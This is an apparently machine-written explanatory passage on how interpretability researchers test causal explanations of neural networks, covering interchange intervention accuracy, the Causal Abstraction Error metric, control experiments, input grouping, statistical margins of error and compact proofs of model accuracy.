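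On school science questions, DAS reached 84% for the position and 99% for the letter in the best layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For the carried 1 in two-digit addition, it reached only 65% in Llama and 35% in Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows which algorithms these models use, so the low scores could mean that DAS missed the carry or that the models add in some other way. This track can rank methods for finding a variable, but it can't measure how often a hypothesized algorithm with a high IIA is the right one.

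*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results on this track of the benchmark. The improvement may come partly from the alignment maps' own computation, since Sutter and colleagues found that complex maps can also score highly on random networks.

### Ten systems and six planted mistakes

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested the metrics themselves in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They assembled ten simulated systems with well-established explanations, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a logic circuit, the 6502 processor, and a Tracr transformer that ranks three numbers. They also wrote false explanations for each system, for example by reversing the transformer's ranks. They then applied over thirty metrics, most of them from outside interpretability research.

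Metrics that compare only ordinary outputs can't reject a false explanation that gets the outputs right. Some measures of stored information assigned high errors to true explanations. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, and six small experiments showed differences between versions of them. Each experiment included one deliberate mistake that ordinary runs don't reveal. The team's own metric is the *Causal Abstraction Error* (CAE).

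| Mistake in the explanation | IIA | CAE without disturbing unmapped parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that affects the prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Omits a backup path | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Adds a link that doesn't exist | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Has the wrong rule for a state that never occurs | Detected | Detected | Detected |
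| Omits a link between two variables | Missed | Detected | Detected |

To compute CAE, researchers repeat these steps:

1. Choose one or more of the explanation's variables at random, and a random value for each.
2. Set those variables in the explanation and calculate its output.
3. Find a state of the detailed system that represents the same values, and set the system to it.
4. On some runs, also overwrite the unmapped parts, which the explanation treats as irrelevant, with random noise.
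5. Run the system, translate its output into the explanation's terms, and measure the difference.

CAE is the average difference,

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D\big(A_{i_t},\; \tau(N_{j_t})\big)$$

where $i_t$ is the *t*-th intervention on the explanation, $j_t$ is the matching intervention on the system with any added noise, and *D* measures the difference between the two outputs. A second version starts from random states of the system and translates them upwards.

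The backup path shows why step 4 matters. The system outputs 1 if *m* is 1 or if two unmapped bits, *a* and *b*, differ. On ordinary runs *a* and *b* never differ, so the explanation "the output equals *m*" always predicts the output correctly. If the test sets all three bits at random, the explanation is wrong a quarter of the time, when *m* is 0 and the other two differ.

The experiment with a wrong intermediate value shows a different weakness of IIA. The system computes *m* = 2*x* and adds 3, while the explanation computes *m* = 3*x*, takes two-thirds of it, and adds 3. If we copy *m* from a source with *x* = 3, the system uses 6 and the explanation uses 9, but both output 9. CAE instead sets *m* to the same number in both, so with *m* = 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

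The last two results for IIA are odd and probably reflect how the team implemented it. In the experiment with the missing link, *m* = 2*x* + 1 and the system outputs 1.5*m* + 0.5, but the explanation computes 3*x* + 2 directly from *x*. With *x* = 1 as the base and *m* copied from *x* = 3, the system outputs 11 and the explanation predicts 5, so an ordinary interchange intervention would detect this mistake. It shouldn't detect a wrong rule for a state that never occurs, because no source can supply that state. The other three misses follow from IIA's definition.

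The benchmark also provides less evidence for disturbing unmapped parts than its size suggests. Step 4 has nothing to disturb in most of the ten systems, so its value shows mainly in the first two experiments, which the team designed to need it. The backup path, like the pathways Liu and Chen planted in language models, never affects ordinary behaviour. Causal scrubbing would accept the explanation that omits the backup path, because *a* and *b* are equal on every input it could draw. Rejecting that explanation makes more sense for someone who plans to intervene on the system than for someone who wants to know how it normally works.

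The added noise can also make a false explanation harder to detect. In the experiment with the unreachable state, the noise sometimes pushed the correctly explained system into states it never normally reaches, which raised the true explanation's error.

Only about 30 interventions were needed to detect most of the false explanations with CAE, though rare mistakes took more. One explanation of Tracr transformers that rank up to 15 numbers fails only when the first number is the smallest. The number of interventions needed to detect this failure grew in proportion to the length of the list and didn't otherwise depend on the transformer's size. But unlike interchange interventions, CAE requires the researcher to specify which activations represent each value of a variable. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that CAE can't rule out translations contrived to make an explanation pass.

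### Controls on the network under study

Researchers don't know the algorithm inside an ordinary language model, but they can measure how easily their search finds a wrong one. They can run the search on an untrained copy of the model. They can also keep the trained model and replace the hypothesized variable with an arbitrary one. For example, a researcher could randomly label each name 0 or 1, then train a rotation whose swaps should change the model's answer whenever the labels differ. The model can't have learned these labels, so any success comes from the flexibility of the search. If the real variable scores 90% and the random label scores 85%, the 90% is weak evidence. The test prompts should be new but use the same names. With new names, this control would score at chance however flexible the search was, because their random labels can't be predicted.

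For the real variable, the researcher should hold out whole inputs, not just pairs. A thousand inputs form a million ordered pairs. If a random fifth of the pairs is held out, every input will still appear in many training pairs, and an alignment that has memorised the inputs can pass. *MIB* goes further and keeps a private test set for indirect object identification, with names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

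### When a hypothesis fits only some inputs

Even a well-controlled IIA of 80% can mean several things. Suppose a network adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the hypothesis is that site *L* holds *a* + *b*. In fact, *L* holds at most 14, and another site holds any excess. If *a* + *b* is 17, *L* holds 14 and the other site holds 3. A swap at *L* succeeds only if the base and source have the same excess.

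For random digits, *a* + *b* is at most 14 on 90% of inputs. Their excess is 0, so every swap among them succeeds. Among the other 10%, only 30% of swaps succeed, and swaps between the two groups always fail. Overall IIA is 0.9² + 0.1² × 0.3, or 81%. The hypothesis holds exactly for 90% of inputs and mostly fails for the rest. A researcher who notices that every failure involves a large sum can add the excess as a second variable, and the revised algorithm passes every swap.

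*Bucketing the Good Apples* turns this kind of diagnosis into a procedure. It first searches for a group of inputs much as the 2021 study of quantifiers searched for cliques, but requires only 98% of the pairs in a group to agree. A classifier then learns to predict which new inputs belong to the group. The classifier is important because the search selects inputs for their agreement, which by itself guarantees a high IIA within the group.

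The paper first applies this to a GPT-2 model trained to compute "(*P* and *Q*) or *R*", where each letter is a fact about whether two tokens match. The starting hypothesis has only one variable, the final answer. DAS found an early site where this hypothesis had an IIA of about 78%. The groups suggest that the site holds only *R*. The table compares the addition example with what such a site would score if each fact were true half the time.

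| Swaps | Addition with a limit of 14 | Site that holds only *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first group | 100% (*a* + *b* is at most 14) | 100% ("*P* and *Q*" is false) |
| Within the second group | 30% (*a* + *b* is above 14) | 100% ("*P* and *Q*" is true) |
| Between the groups | 0% | 50% |
| All swaps | 81% | 81% |

Both networks have the same overall IIA, but the second hypothesis fails only when a swap is between groups. This suggests that the missing variable is "*P* and *Q*", which separates the groups. The team added it to the algorithm, and DAS located it almost perfectly at another position. Repeating the procedure on an earlier, weaker site for "*P* and *Q*" then isolated *P*.

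The 100% for the second group is weaker evidence than it looks, because when "*P* and *Q*" is true, the answer is always "true". No swap within the group should change it, so a site with no effect would also score 100%. The paper concludes that the model computes "(*P* and *Q*) or *R*" and not the equivalent "(*P* or *R*) and (*Q* or *R*)". But it reports searches only for the variables of the first formula, so we don't know how well the second formula's variables would have scored.

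In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, the hypothesis fitted only one of two groups of inputs. The model was given ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about who filled what. The hypothesis was that it stores the position of the relevant sentence and retrieves the name from there. Only 24% of input pairs agreed with the hypothesis in both directions. The group that fitted was mainly questions about the first three sentences and the last one. Among new inputs that a classifier assigned to this group using features of the model's activations, IIA was 98%. The hypothesis therefore describes well how the model handles the ends of the list, but another mechanism is needed to explain the middle.

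A third test shows how a group can fit for a trivial reason. The team used a variant of DAS to look for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language people speak in a city. IIA was only 14% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two cities that share it shouldn't change the answer, so the high scores are not evidence that the subspace holds the language.

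### How many swaps are enough

Researchers estimate IIA from a sample of swaps, so part of any difference between two scores may be chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies standard statistical bounds to such scores. If a researcher draws *n* swaps independently, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$\big|\text{measured IIA} - \text{true IIA}\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

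At 95% confidence, 100 swaps give a margin of error of 14 percentage points, and 1,000 swaps give 4 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,600 swaps. The formula assumes independent draws, so it would greatly overstate the precision of a million swaps among 1,000 inputs.

This bound holds only if the researcher fixes *n* in advance. Someone who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good has more chances to be misled. Asiaee therefore recommends *confidence sequences*, which remain valid whenever the researcher stops. One kind works like a series of bets against a candidate value *m* for the true IIA. The gambler starts with 1 unit, and after *n* swaps has

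$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t(y_t - m)\big)$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if swap *t* succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results. If *m* is the true IIA, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out *m* once the gambler has 20 units.

For example, suppose *m* is 0.9, the stake is 0.5, and every swap succeeds. The gambler's money grows by 5% each time and passes 20 units after 62 swaps, which rules out an IIA of 90% or less. This method confirmed a score of at least 90% after 64 swaps in one of Asiaee's experiments, on a pruned network that recognises handwritten digits, while a more conservative confidence sequence needed 1,141 swaps.

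Researchers often want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. They can do this without biasing the score by giving each swap less weight the more they oversample it. They also need wider margins if they report the best of many locations. For 100 locations, a simple correction is to replace *δ* with *δ*/100.

A score depends on which swaps the researcher samples, and different swaps test different claims, so a narrow margin of error doesn't make the score meaningful. For example, two precise estimates put the pruned network's agreement with the original at 99% when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

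Different tests can give very different scores for the same task. Asiaee also studied circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, by copying the circuit's activations from an intact prompt into an altered one. A 13-head circuit restored 97% of the model's preference for the right name, and a 3-head circuit restored 96%. Causal scrubbing scores for this task are much lower, but they don't contradict these figures because they measure something different. Asiaee states that statistical certainty about a score leaves open whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

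### Turning an explanation into a proof

Sampling can't rule out failures on untested inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) instead uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The researcher writes a program, the *verifier*, that calculates this worst-case bound from the network's weights with the help of the explanation. A better explanation should give a higher bound or a shorter calculation.

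The paper studies small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. A proof that uses no explanation of how the network works would run it on every input, which for four numbers from 0 to 63 means 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. If the network attends most to the largest number and copies it, a verifier could instead check how strongly attention favours the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs, then combine the worst cases into a bound for the whole list.

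A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the verifier works from the actual weights. If attention doesn't favour larger numbers, the calculation gives a low bound. Mistakes also can't cancel out on average, as they can in causal scrubbing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that the method lets researchers judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, since accuracy raises the bound and simplicity shortens the proof. The method can also grade explanations found in other ways, and the paper cites two later studies that apply it.

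The networks in the 2024 paper had one layer and no MLPs, and the team couldn't greatly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention heads copy. The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is the part of each component that the explanation doesn't cover. Causal scrubbing measures the average damage from resampling this part, but a proof has to cover the worst case. If ten components each have an unexplained error of 0.3 in either direction, the errors typically add up to about 1 when their signs are random, but the proof has to allow for 3. With more components, the worst-case total soon exceeds the network's margin for a right answer, and the bound becomes useless. The team suggests replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which would give up the guarantee.
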